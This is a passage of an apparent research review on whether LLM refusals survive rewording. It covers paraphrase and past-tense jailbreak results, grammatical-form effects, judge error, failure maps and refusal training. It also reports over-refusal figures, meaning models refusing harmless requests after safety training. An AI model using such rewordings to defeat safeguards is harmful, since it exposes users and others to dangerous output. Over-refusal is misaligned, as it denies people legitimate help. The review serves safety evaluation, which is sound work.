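When the seed is a harmful request, the error is a variant that the model answers. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) tested for this in January 2026 on two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The seeds were 65 or 66 requests, for things like malicious code and ransom notes, that the model had already refused. Heverin ran 25 reworded versions of each, for 3,274 runs in total, and labeled the responses by hand as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. GPT-4o refused 95.6 percent of the variants and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7 percent. But 18 of GPT-4o's seeds (28 percent) and 21 of GPT-4.1's (32 percent) had at least one variant that the model did not refuse.

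Both figures can be true because a seed is more likely to show at least one failure when the tester tries more variants of it. If a model refuses each variant with probability p, independently of the others, it refuses all n variants with probability pⁿ. At 90 percent and five variants, that is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so 41 percent of seeds would show a failure. With 25 variants, the model would refuse all of them for only 7 percent of seeds. The share of seeds with a failure therefore isn't comparable between studies that use different numbers of variants.

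A model's responses to variants of one seed are correlated, because the variants concern the same subject, ask for the same thing and often share the words that the model reacts to. If the seed lies close to the refusal boundary, its variants probably do too. Suppose a model always refuses variants of 80 out of 100 seeds and refuses variants of the other 20 half the time. Its average refusal rate is 90 percent, but it refuses all five variants for about 81 seeds, instead of the 59 expected if every variant had an independent 90 percent chance of refusal. If p is the refusal rate for a seed's n variants, the average of pⁿ over the seeds is never less than the nth power of the average p, so uneven refusal rates can only raise the number of seeds for which the model refuses every variant.

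The failures Heverin found were clustered in this way. If variants had failed independently of one another, about 67 percent of GPT-4o's seeds and 74 percent of GPT-4.1's would have had at least one failure, more than twice the share Heverin found. GPT-4o's 71 failures came from only 18 seeds, about four each. It failed on roughly one in six variants of those seeds and on no variants of the others, so the average of 95.6 percent doesn't describe either group. A list of the weak seeds would be more useful to a developer than a higher average.

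The content of the request mattered more than its wording. Neither model produced malware code for any variant, but GPT-4o complied at least partly with 16 percent of the ransom-note variants and GPT-4.1 with 24 percent. These percentages equal 4 and 6 out of 25, which could be the variants of a single seed prompt, so the comparison may rest on very few seeds. Some variants also asked for less detail or a more general description, and a model that answers these milder requests may be drawing a sensible distinction rather than failing to refuse.

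### How chance and mislabeling shift the figures

Heverin ran each variant once, so a failure could come from the new wording or from random sampling. Sending the unchanged seed as many times as there are variants and comparing the results would separate the two causes.

Chance alone can make refusal look quite unstable. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) collected 20 responses to each of 876 harmful prompts from four open models, using five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices) at each of four temperatures, without changing the wording. The label switched between refusal, partial answer and compliance at least once for 18 to 28 percent of the prompts, depending on the model. That share is nearly as large as the one Heverin found with rewording, though the comparison is loose because Larsen's models are smaller. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 5 percent at temperature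 0 to 24 percent at temperature 1. A single response from that model matched the majority label for its prompt 92.5 percent of the time. Instability was again concentrated in certain kinds of requests. Of 112 requests involving copyrighted text, 89 percent were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were.

Part of this instability comes from the model that judges the responses. Larsen's two judge models agreed on 89.1 percent of about 35,000 responses. The label changed for 32 percent of Llama prompts according to one judge and 27 percent according to the other. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts at temperature 0, yet one judge labeled those responses inconsistently for nine of the prompts. A judge's label can also depend on phrasing. Pinneri and Louizos found that a safety classifier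 scored one polite refusal at 0.98 (safe) and another with the same meaning at 0.41 (unsafe).

Results also depend on how researchers count partial answers. Across Larsen's four models, an average of 25 percent of prompts changed label under the three-way scheme, compared with 18 percent when partial answers counted as compliance and 11 percent when they counted as refusal. In Gondil's study, GPT-5.2 predicted its own refusals better than Llama 3.1 405B did if partial refusals counted as refusals, and much worse if they didn't.

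A tester can correct an average rate for judge error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from medical screening. Let θ be the true refusal rate, q₁ the share of real refusals that the judge recognizes, and q₀ the share of non-refusals that it recognizes. The measured rate m is then, on average,

m = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

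θ = (m + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If a model refuses 95 percent of harmful prompts and the judge has q₁ = 0.97 and q₀ = 0.90, the measured refusal rate is 92.7 percent, which makes the model's failure rate appear almost 50 percent higher than it is. To use the correction, the tester needs to estimate q₁ and q₀ from a sample of responses labeled by humans. In one of the paper's examples, with a weaker judge, about 200 labels were enough to narrow the uncertainty interval to less than ten percentage points.

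The formula corrects the average without identifying which labels are wrong, so it can't correct a count of unstable seeds, which is much more sensitive to error. If a model refuses all 25 variants of every seed and a judge misses 3 percent of refusals at random, the chance that a seed gets at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.97²⁵, or 53 percent, and more than half the seeds would look unstable. Real judges tend to repeat their mistakes on similar texts, which would lower that figure. Checking every apparent failure a second time would remove most of these errors, and it takes little work when failures are rare, as with Heverin's two models, which produced only 158 between them.

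### Maps of behavior over a grid

A neighborhood test examines the boundary around one prompt at a time. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (February 2026) tried to map the whole landscape. Their map is a grid of 25 by 25 cells. One axis runs from direct to highly indirect phrasing, and the other from no claimed authority to a strong claim of it. A language model scores each prompt from 0 to 1 on both axes, which places it in a cell. The target model responds to the prompt, two judge models rate the response for ten kinds of harm, and the worst rating becomes the prompt's score. Each cell keeps only the prompt with the highest score so far. The search started with 100 prompts, then spent 15,000 rounds altering stored prompts and testing the results.

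| Target model | Cells filled (of 625) | Filled cells scoring above 0.5 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 394 | 370 (94%) | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 (64%) | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 452 | 0 | 0.47 |

The maps differ greatly between models. Harmful responses cover nearly all of the explored area for Llama 3 8B. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, they form patches with safe cells in between. GPT-5 Mini never scored above 0.50 with any search method. Munshi and colleagues describe this as a "hard ceiling" on moderate misbehavior, but it may be a result of the scoring. The study's settings give equal weight to the judges' safe-or-unsafe votes and the judges' probability ratings, so a response that both judges vote safe can probably score no more than 0.50. If so, neither judge voted any of GPT-5 Mini's responses unsafe, and its average score of 0.47 doesn't indicate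 moderate harm.

Each cell records the worst response found, so, as in Heverin's count, one success or one judging error is enough to mark it as harmful. The search made an average of 24 attempts per cell, so a model that refuses most prompts can still produce a map of mostly harmful cells. An empty cell means only that the search placed no prompt there. On GPT-OSS-20B, a different search method with the same budget filled 63 percent of the cells instead of 36 percent, but found half as many harmful ones.

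The choice of axes matters even more. The map has no axis for subject, so neighboring cells may hold prompts on different subjects, such as fraud and violence. A smooth patch therefore doesn't show that a model responds smoothly to changes in one request. If the axes were harm category and language, the same responses would produce a different map, perhaps with sharp edges where this one has none. Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that two dimensions lose information.

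Some of the pattern may come from the model that scores the prompts to place them on the map. Munshi and colleagues report narrow bands of safer behavior in Llama's map at authority levels of about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80, and suggest that models recognize authority in discrete steps. But language models often give round numbers when asked for a score between 0 and 1. If the scores came in steps of 0.05, no prompts would fall in four of the map's 25 rows, centered on 0.18, 0.38, 0.58 and 0.78, and three of those rows are close to the reported bands. Redrawing the map with 20 rows, or with a different scorer, would show whether the bands come from Llama's behavior or from the scoring.

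## Does a learned refusal survive a change of wording?

In 2024, putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to defeat refusal in most leading models. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) reworded the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set, as questions about the past. They tried 20 rewordings of each request and counted a failure if any of them got a harmful answer. By this count, GPT-4o failed on 88 percent of the requests, compared with 1 percent when asked directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0 to 53 percent and Llama 3 8B from 0 to 27 percent. Allowing 20 tries inflates these figures, but GPT-4o failed on 57 percent of the requests after a single try.

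Questions about the future worked less well, with 61 percent for GPT-4o and only 5 percent for Claude. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested that refusal training may have included more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or that models may treat questions about the past as historical and therefore less dangerous. If the second explanation is correct, the models are not entirely wrong, since historians do ask such questions, but they should not reply with usable instructions.

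Direct fine-tuning closed the gap but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, mixed these with ordinary conversations, and tested the model on the other 50. When refusals made up 5 percent of the training data, compliance with harmful past-tense requests fell from 74 percent to 0, but refusal of harmless requests on similar subjects rose from 3 to 22 percent. When they made up 2 percent, harmful compliance was 24 percent and refusal of harmless requests was 6 percent. The model therefore easily learned to refuse past-tense requests that were not in its training data. The test covered only direct and past-tense requests, so it couldn't show whether the training also worked for other rewordings.

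### Eight grammatical forms

Turning a command into a question about the past changes both its tense and its grammatical mood, which marks a sentence as a command, question, statement or supposition. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of these two changes. The researchers started from the same 100 harmful requests, all phrased as commands, and 100 harmless ones on related subjects. A language model rewrote each request in seven other forms: present-, past- and future-tense questions, a passive question, an indirect statement, a conditional, and a nominalized version, in which a noun replaces the main verb. The researchers then collected ten responses to every harmful version from each of 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and counted a failure if a judge model found any of the ten harmful.

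All 16 models did worst on the conditional form. The gap between commands and conditionals ranged from 15 percentage points for Tulu 3 70B to 71 points for Apertus 8B. Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps, and in three model families the larger model had the wider one.

Ten tries make the effect look larger, just as extra variants of a seed raise the count of failures in a neighborhood test. Klerings and colleagues studied a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, in more detail. Its gap was 60 points with ten tries but 24 points when they took only its most likely response. The change of form therefore weakened refusal substantially but did not remove it.

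When requests were phrased as conditionals instead of commands, Gemma 2 2B's refusal rate fell from 100% to 76% on the 100 harmful requests and from 25% to 8% on the harmless ones. The conditional form seems to have made the model less cautious in general, not only less likely to recognize the harm.

### Did the models still recognize the harm?

To find out, Klerings and colleagues built a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states. They averaged the states over each prompt's tokens, one layer at a time, and took 70 percent of the commands to compute the average state for harmful prompts, μ₁, and for harmless ones, μ₀. A new prompt with state h then gets the score

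s(h) = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₀)

and counts as harmful if the score, averaged over the layers, is at least zero. The probe saw only commands in training. Applied to the remaining 30 percent of the prompts, it was right about 70 percent of the time, and its accuracy was much the same in all eight forms.

The researchers conclude that the models' recognition of harm stays intact and that something else must make refusal fail. The first claim is a little too strong. The probe is 70 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and the models refuse harmful commands far more reliably than that accuracy could explain. The probe evidently misses much of the information the models use to decide whether to refuse. Its results do show that the part of the harm signal it can detect doesn't disappear when the grammar changes.

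They next looked for this other factor in Gemma 2 2B. A sparse autoencoder split the model's early internal states into features, each with its own direction d. For each feature they computed d · ∇R, where R measures how strongly the model's state points toward refusal and ∇R is the change in the state that would raise R fastest. A large value means strengthening the feature should push the model toward refusing. They kept the features that also responded differently to commands and conditionals in unrelated text, and chose one that an automatically generated description links to imperative verbs.

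Strengthening this feature made the model refuse all 97 reworded harmful requests that it had previously answered. Random features at the same strength made it refuse 18 percent of them. The result is less striking because the researchers had picked a strength that pushed R above its usual level for refused prompts. Strengthening the feature also made the model refuse about half to two thirds of the harmless requests that it had previously answered, depending on the form.

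Weakening the feature is the better test of whether refusal needs a command. It stopped the model refusing 23 of the 100 harmful commands, but only 8 of them got a harmful answer. The command form clearly contributes to refusal, but harmful content is usually enough without it. A command alone doesn't cause refusal either, since three of the larger models refused at most 1 percent of everyday requests phrased as commands. Klerings and colleagues describe the mechanism as a soft "and", in which harmful content and a familiar form together lead the model to refuse. They found similar features in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

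### Where the dependence on commands comes from

The most obvious possible cause is the training data. Klerings and colleagues audited the public fine-tuning data of three model families, Olmo 3, Apertus and Tulu 3, by classifying the last sentence of each user prompt as a command or a question. Commands made up 59 to 87 percent, depending on the family and the stage of training, and 96 to 97 percent of the sentences were in the active voice. In Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, the safety examples were more evenly balanced than the rest, but the models still refused commands more reliably. The researchers attribute this to the influence of all the other data.

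They then fine-tuned three copies of the pretrained-only version of Llama 3.1 8B themselves, using a tenth of Tulu 3's example conversations. The first copy's training data had no safety examples, the second's had safety examples phrased as commands, and the third's had safety examples in a mixture of forms. Safety examples made up about 1 percent of the data for the second and third copies. The table gives the rate of compliance with harmful requests within ten tries.

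| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Indirect statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Question, present | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Question, past | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Question, future | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Question, passive | 76% | 49% | 13% |
| Nominalized | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |

The first two columns show the same model with and without the refusals, so they measure how far the refusals spread more directly than any test of a finished model can. Learning to refuse commands also reduced failures on other forms of request, but very unevenly. It removed 81 percent of the failures on indirect statements, between a third and a half of those on questions, 18 percent of those on nominalized requests, and only 6 percent of those on conditionals.

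Mixing the forms reduced average harmful compliance across all eight from 41 to 11.5 percent. Klerings and colleagues summarize the result as a fall in the worst case from 85 to 8 percent, but those figures are for the conditional. The third copy did worst on the plain command, where harmful compliance rose from 0 to 23 percent. They suspect that this copy had too few refused commands relative to the many it learned to obey. A developer could presumably avoid this increase by adding varied examples to the old ones instead of replacing them.

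The third copy did as well as the second on tests of knowledge, arithmetic, common sense and instruction-following. None of these tests measures over-refusal, which was the side effect of the past-tense repair. The experiment is also weaker evidence about what causes the gap than about how to reduce it. Varied refusals can remove most of the gap in a freshly trained model, but the balanced safety data of Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 suggests that varied refusals alone may not be enough in a full-sized training run.

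### Changes that go beyond grammar

A request can also be reworded with a language game, which alters text by a fixed rule that a reader can undo. In *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, Long, Peng and colleagues (2026) adjusted such rules slightly to create games that were nearly the same. Models that had learned to refuse requests in one game failed to refuse them in even minimal variations of it. Refusals carried over better between grammatical forms, where training on commands reduced the failures on ordinary questions. A possible reason is that pretraining data contains many commands and questions that mean the same thing, but no examples of a newly invented game.

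In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) compared requests made in one message with the same requests spread over a conversation, single images with several images, and original texts with translations. They designed the versions to have equivalent content, but the safety of the responses differed.

Addepalli and colleagues at DeepMind, whose definition of a neighborhood appeared earlier, tested refusals with natural language. For each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, they collected about 1,000 plain paraphrases and about 1,000 natural questions on the same subject that no one had written to get around a model's training. GPT-4o refused all 100 original requests. At least one paraphrase got a harmful answer for 67 of them, and at least one related question did for 89. On average, 22 of the 1,000 paraphrases and 36 of the 1,000 related questions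 got harmful answers, so GPT-4o withstood more than 96 percent of both. The averages are the relevant figures for an ordinary user who asks once, while the counts of 67 and 89 are more relevant to a determined person who can try many wordings.

GPT-4o, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 72B refused every original request, but failed more often on related questions than on paraphrases. GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Mistral models answered 11 to 35 percent of the originals, and failed more often on paraphrases than on related questions. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that the first three models had seen the test requests, or something close to them, in training. If so, their refusals carried over better to paraphrases of known requests than to new questions on the same subject. This is a guess, because the developers haven't published their safety data.

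A more recent comparison found less cause for concern. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, gave 370 harmful requests to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They presented each request in its original English, as a paraphrase, in Chinese, in a mix of the two languages, and as an indirect or hypothetical question. No form made all five models less safe. Of 20 comparisons with the original wording, six showed a statistically significant difference, and in five of those the new wording made the model safer.

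Different requests failed in different forms, however. Of the requests that a model handled safely in the original wording, 5 to 13 percent got a harmful answer in at least one other form. Chance doesn't explain this, because no new failures appeared when Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording to two of the models five times at temperature 0. The same rewordings also made the models refuse 6 to 18 percent of a set of harmless requests that they had answered before.

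Models handled indirect and hypothetical questions well in this study, which is odd because conditionals were the worst form in *Mood Matters*. DeepSeek-V3's harmful compliance rate even fell, from 18.9 to 6.8 percent. The difference is probably partly because Zhou and colleagues took one response per prompt instead of ten, and their judging criteria required usable harmful detail, not just a harmful reply. The rewriting also matters, since only 82 percent of the indirect questions were judged to have kept the original intent, compared with 92 to 94 percent for the other forms. A hypothetical question can drift into a harmless abstract one, which a model can answer without making a mistake. Klerings and colleagues checked only samples of their rewrites by hand, mainly for correct grammar, so some of the failures they counted may be answers to harmless questions.

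### Do alarming words trigger refusal?

Researchers disagree about how far refusal depends on particular words. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, report that models with good safety scores, including Gemini 3 Pro, became unsafe when the test prompts contained no alarming words. Kwon (2026) ran a matched comparison in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*. One very small model refused every harmful prompt with or without alarming words, and a weaker one refused 66 percent with them and 59 percent without.

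Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) found in *Which Words a Model Fears* that refusal partly survives a change of wording. They measured the effect of single words in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Adding one unrelated alarming word to harmful prompts that the models had previously answered raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points. Replacing one alarming word with a milder synonym lowered refusal by 8 to 23 points on harmful prompts and by 5 to 29 points on harmless ones. Replacing a neutral word with a synonym changed refusal of the harmless prompts by at most 5 points, so the effect comes from the kind of word and not from the editing.

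These are large effects for one word, but most refusals survived the word change. The harmfulness of responses to the harmful prompts rose by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means many of the lost refusals didn't turn into dangerous answers. The eight models differed in their sensitivity to individual words, but 60 words ranked among the most alarming 1 percent for all of them.

Part of the dispute may be over what counts as changing the wording without changing the request. For a quarter of the harmful prompts, Zhang and colleagues could find no harmless-sounding substitute with the same meaning, because the alarming word named the harm itself. In such cases, a model that reacts to the word is also reacting to the request. They used language models, not people, to check that the other substitutes kept the meaning.

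### Old models and new forms

Much of this evidence comes from older or smaller models. The past-tense and DeepMind tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and *Mood Matters* used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues included recent families such as Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, but only in small sizes. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 are larger but no longer current, and Gemini 3 Pro is the newest large model in any of these experiments. The percentages therefore aren't reliable estimates for the strongest models of late 2026.

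Zhou and colleagues found little sign of the high failure rates that earlier studies had reported for translated requests, and they think safety training has improved there. But improvement on a known form of request is weak evidence of improvement on a new one. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried an older attack, which adds a computer-generated string of characters to the request, it succeeded on 47 percent of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and on 1 percent with the newer GPT-4o. When they put requests in the past tense, an attack nobody had yet publicized, it succeeded on 47 percent with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65 percent with GPT-4o, according to the same judge. A current model that refuses past-tense requests may have learned to recognize harmful requests despite changes of wording, or its developers may have added past-tense examples to its training.

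### Training on varied wording

If refusal examples come in unusual forms and harmless examples don't, a model can learn to refuse the form. In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by putting harmful and harmless requests into the same seven kinds of disguise, including role-play and translation, so that the disguise no longer predicted the right response. They also trained the model to restate the plain request before responding to it. They built the training set from only 250 harmful and 500 harmless requests.

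In a further version, they penalized the model for treating two forms of one request differently. At the point where the response begins, they compute a score s, the model's preference for its likeliest refusing token over its likeliest answering token. For three forms of the same request, with average score s̄, training then minimizes

L = L₀ + λ (Var(s) + γA)

Here L₀ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and λ and γ are weights. The variance term pulls the three scores together. A model could minimize that term and still be consistently wrong, so A pushes the average score, s̄, to the correct side. A is max(0, m − s̄) for a harmful request and max(0, m + s̄) for a harmless one, where m is the desired margin.

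The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B. Refusal is averaged over five sets of altered harmful prompts, and over-refusal is measured on a set of harmless requests chosen to look dangerous.

| Training | Refusal of harmful prompts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.1% | 25.7% |
| Harmful requests only | 38.7% | 65.6% |
| With plain harmless requests | 40.8% | 72.7% |
| With disguised harmless requests | 43.6% | 76.0% |
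| With plain harmless requests and restating | 47.5% | 52.9% |
| With disguised harmless requests and restating | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| The same, with the consistency penalty | 46.7% | 17.4% |

Disguising the harmless requests was meant to keep the model from refusing a request just because it was disguised. On its own, this did little for safety and slightly raised over-refusal. It helped only when the model also had to restate the request, and then it mainly improved safety. The consistency penalty brought over-refusal below its starting point, but it also removed much of the safety gain.

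That last result also depends on the settings and the model. Of the settings for m and γ that Wu and colleagues tried, only the original one both improved safety and reduced over-refusal relative to the untrained model. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the same method improved safety but raised over-refusal by 8 to 13 points.

The safety gains extended to kinds of disguise that were not in the training. Across 15 new families of disguise and three models, the average harmful compliance rate fell from 47 to 12 percent with the consistency penalty, and to 10 percent with a more cautious version of the training. This is far better than the narrow repairs Long and colleagues describe. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different disguises, but it suggests that models learn more from several kinds of disguise, together with practice in finding the request behind them, than from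 many examples of one kind.

Developers can also change the request instead of the model. Broomfield and colleagues built a guardrail that rewrites each input into a structure that is easier to check for harm. It significantly increased refusal of harmful inputs without causing over-refusal. If the rewriting also works on structures its designers didn't foresee, the model's refusals don't need to carry over to those structures.

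Defenses that don't target grammatical form help less. One such method trains a model to go back to refusing even after it has begun a harmful answer. Klerings and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 2 9B trained this way and found that the gap between commands and the worst grammatical form had narrowed only from 25 to 19 points.

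## Does training on one kind of harm protect against other kinds?

Developers need refusals to carry over to new kinds of harm, as well as to reworded requests for the same harm. In a held-out-category test, researchers train a model to refuse one kind of harmful request, such as requests for help with harassment, and then measure how it responds to kinds they left out of training, such as requests for help with chemical weapons.

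Harm categories overlap, so training examples from one category can also teach a model about another. A request for a program that steals personal data concerns both malware and privacy, so researchers who want to hold out privacy must remove such requests from the malware examples. If the starting model already refuses most harmful requests, its refusals in the held-out category may come from earlier training. A cleaner test starts from a helpful-only model, which developers have trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. A second model, trained on the same number of examples from all categories, including the held-out one, shows how much protection direct training would have given.

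### Training on harassment or illegal activity alone

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, ran this test on Mistral 7B, a small open model. They first fine-tuned the pretrained version on ordinary instructions to get a helpful-only model. They then trained 12 copies of it, each on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm for four "broad" copies, only harassment for another four, and only illegal activity for the last four.

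The four copies in each group were trained on responses with different ethical outlooks. The researchers produced these responses with a method called Constitutional AI. The helpful-only model answered a harmful prompt, then a much larger model criticized and revised the answer over three rounds, using a written constitution. One constitution was consequentialist, which means judging actions by their results. Another was deontological, with strict duties that good results cannot override. A third was based on Aristotle's virtue ethics, and the last described a subordinate AI that leaves all ultimate goals to humans. All four led to refusals, but for different reasons. When a user asked how to ruin a coworker's reputation, the consequentialist response warned of damage to the whole team, while the deontological one cited the coworker's dignity.

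Two judge models checked 700 candidate harassment prompts for chemical or biological content, and the researchers removed the two prompts that the judges flagged. The same check found no misinformation among 700 prompts about illegal activity. The experiment therefore has two properly held-out categories: chemical and biological harm for the models trained on harassment, and misinformation for those trained on illegal activity.

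The main test used 240 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Each model responded to each request five times, and Claude Sonnet 4 labeled each response harmful or safe. The table shows the harmful compliance rate, averaged over the four constitutions. Asterisks mark the properly held-out categories.

| Kind of harm (number of requests) | Helpful-only | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal activity only |
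|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological (42) | 97.6% | 10.1% | 39.3%* | 9.0% |
| Cybercrime (52) | 89.2% | 12.4% | 32.5% | 15.4% |
| Harassment (21) | 85.7% | 4.1% | 6.2% | 9.8% |
| Other harmful content (18) | 95.6% | 3.1% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| Illegal activity (53) | 93.2% | 6.7% | 16.4% | 9.7% |
| Misinformation (54) | 90.7% | 9.1% | 26.7% | 20.5%* |
| All (240) | 92.1% | 8.6% | 24.8% | 13.1% |

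Training on one kind of harm also protected substantially against other kinds. Training on 500 refusals of harassment requests reduced harmful answers to chemical and biological requests about two thirds as much as broad training did. For misinformation requests, training on illegal activity achieved 86 percent of the reduction from broad training. But models trained on harassment still gave harmful answers to more than a third of the chemical and biological requests, about four times the rate after broad training.

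Training on illegal activity seems to protect against chemical and biological harm as well as broad training does. This result is weaker evidence that protection carries over between kinds of harm, because the researchers did not remove chemical and biological content from the illegal-activity examples. The categories are also loose. For example, the chemical and biological category includes a question about where to buy party drugs.

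Del Pinal and colleagues report no test on harmless requests. Half of each training set was ordinary examples, so the models probably didn't learn to refuse everything, but they may have become too cautious about anything that looks dangerous. This happened in *Safety for Whom?* (2026), where training a model to refuse harmful political requests improved its safety broadly but also raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from 2 to 74 percent.

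### What "projectability" means

Del Pinal and colleagues take the term "projectability" from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who asked which patterns in observed cases we may extend to new ones. They define it as the degree to which an alignment method keeps working as expected as test tasks become less like the training tasks. They argue that developers should measure it separately, because the constitution that works best on familiar harms may not work best on unfamiliar ones. The next table gives each constitution's harmful compliance rates.

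| Constitution | All harms, broad training | All harms, harassment only | All harms, illegal activity only | Chemical and biological, harassment only | Misinformation, illegal activity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% | 44.3% | 13.3% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% | 36.7% | 15.2% |
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 31.9% | 24.4% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% | 44.3% | 28.9% |

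The virtue constitution was safest after broad training, but the consequentialist one was safest after training on harassment alone. After training on illegal activity alone, the constitutions ranked in the same order as after broad training.

The evidence for a change in ranking is weak. The significance tests treat the five responses to each request as independent, although a model that answers a request once will often answer it again. If each request counted only once, the gap between 18.5 and 22.0 percent could easily be due to chance. The researchers also trained only one model per condition, so they cannot tell whether a difference comes from the constitution or from the training run. Neither problem threatens the main finding, since every narrowly trained model was at least 56 percentage points safer than the helpful-only model. The subordinate constitution also did worst overall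 in all three groups.

A model with a low harmful compliance rate may have learned a particular ethical outlook or may have just learned to refuse. To find out which, the researchers asked each model whether it would endorse 360 statements typical of utilitarianism, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics or deference to authority. The helpful-only model agreed with the utilitarian position 61 percent of the time and the duty-based one 63 percent of the time. After training on harassment alone, those figures were 84 and 32 percent for the consequentialist model and 35 and 96 percent for the deontological model. Training on refusals of harassment had evidently changed how the models answered abstract questions about ethics.

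Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that narrow training can bring out a whole ethical persona rather than just a generic good assistant. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The training responses spell out their moral reasoning, so a model could learn to write in terms of duties or outcomes, and then agree with statements that use the same vocabulary, without deciding hard cases that way. The other two constitutions provide less support. The helpful-only model already agreed with virtue ethics 93 percent of the time, which left little room for change, and the broadly trained subordinate model mostly gave hedged answers.

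### Transfer in models with more training behind them

OpenAI ran a similar test with reinforcement learning, described in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare in realistic conversations, which made up a small part of a larger training mixture. A comparison model started from the same point and was trained with the same amount of computation, but without these conversations. The model trained with them did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, which covered topics including deception, harmful advice and mental health.

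They then left whole domains out of the trait conversations. A model whose conversations included no health or science still improved on health evaluations, and one whose conversations were all about health improved on tests for deception and for exploiting flaws in a scoring system. This transfer differs from the kind in the Mistral experiment, because honesty about a diagnosis and about a contract is one trait applied to two subjects, while refusing to harass someone and refusing to help make a weapon require recognizing different harms. Still, the result suggests that transfer is not limited to small models or to refusal.

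Strengthening refusal of one harm can also protect against others in a model that already has safety training. In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) located a small set of weights that contribute to refusal of one category of harm. They fine-tuned those weights in two copies of the model, one to refuse harmful prompts in that category and one to comply, and added the difference between the two copies to the original. For crime in Llama 3.1 8B, this raised refusal from 84.5 to 100 percent on HarmBench and from 32 to 84 percent on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that includes disguised requests. Refusal of harmless prompts rose only from 1.2 to 2.6 percent, though they chose the strength of the edit partly to keep that figure low. Crime overlaps with most of the prompts in both sets, so this is a looser test than one that filters out the trained category. The edit may also have strengthened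 refusals that the model's developers had already taught.

### Removing refusal from one domain

The reverse experiment starts with a model that refuses many kinds of request and trains it to stop refusing one of them. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, did this with Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They collected the models' own refusals in one domain and made those refusals less likely, without showing the models any harmful answers. For a prompt x and a refusal y, training minimizes the average of

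L = −(2/β) log σ(−β log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)])

Here p is the probability the model gives the refusal during training, p₀ is the probability the original model gave it, β is a setting, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the refusal becomes less likely than it was at the start, and training changes the model less and less once the refusal is rare.

One set of runs removed refusals of cybersecurity requests, and another removed refusals in a general "safety" domain drawn from several public collections of harmful prompts. The table shows refusal rates in seven domains.

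| Domain | Mistral, original | Cybersecurity removed | Safety removed | Qwen, original | Cybersecurity removed | Safety removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% | 93% | 10% | 13% |
| General safety | 94% | 64% | 37% | 98% | 91% | 18% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| Bias | 97% | 95% | 40% | 100% | 95% | 62% |
| Sensitive content | 23% | 24% | 17% | 35% | 25% | 7% |
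| Medical and legal | 46% | 40% | 17% | 42% | 42% | 33% |
| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 10% | 32% | 32% | 25% |

Removing cybersecurity refusals did limited damage to refusals in other domains. The largest loss was a 30-point drop in Mistral's general safety refusals. Removing general safety refusals did far more damage. In both models, it left cybersecurity refusals even lower than the general safety refusals the researchers had targeted.

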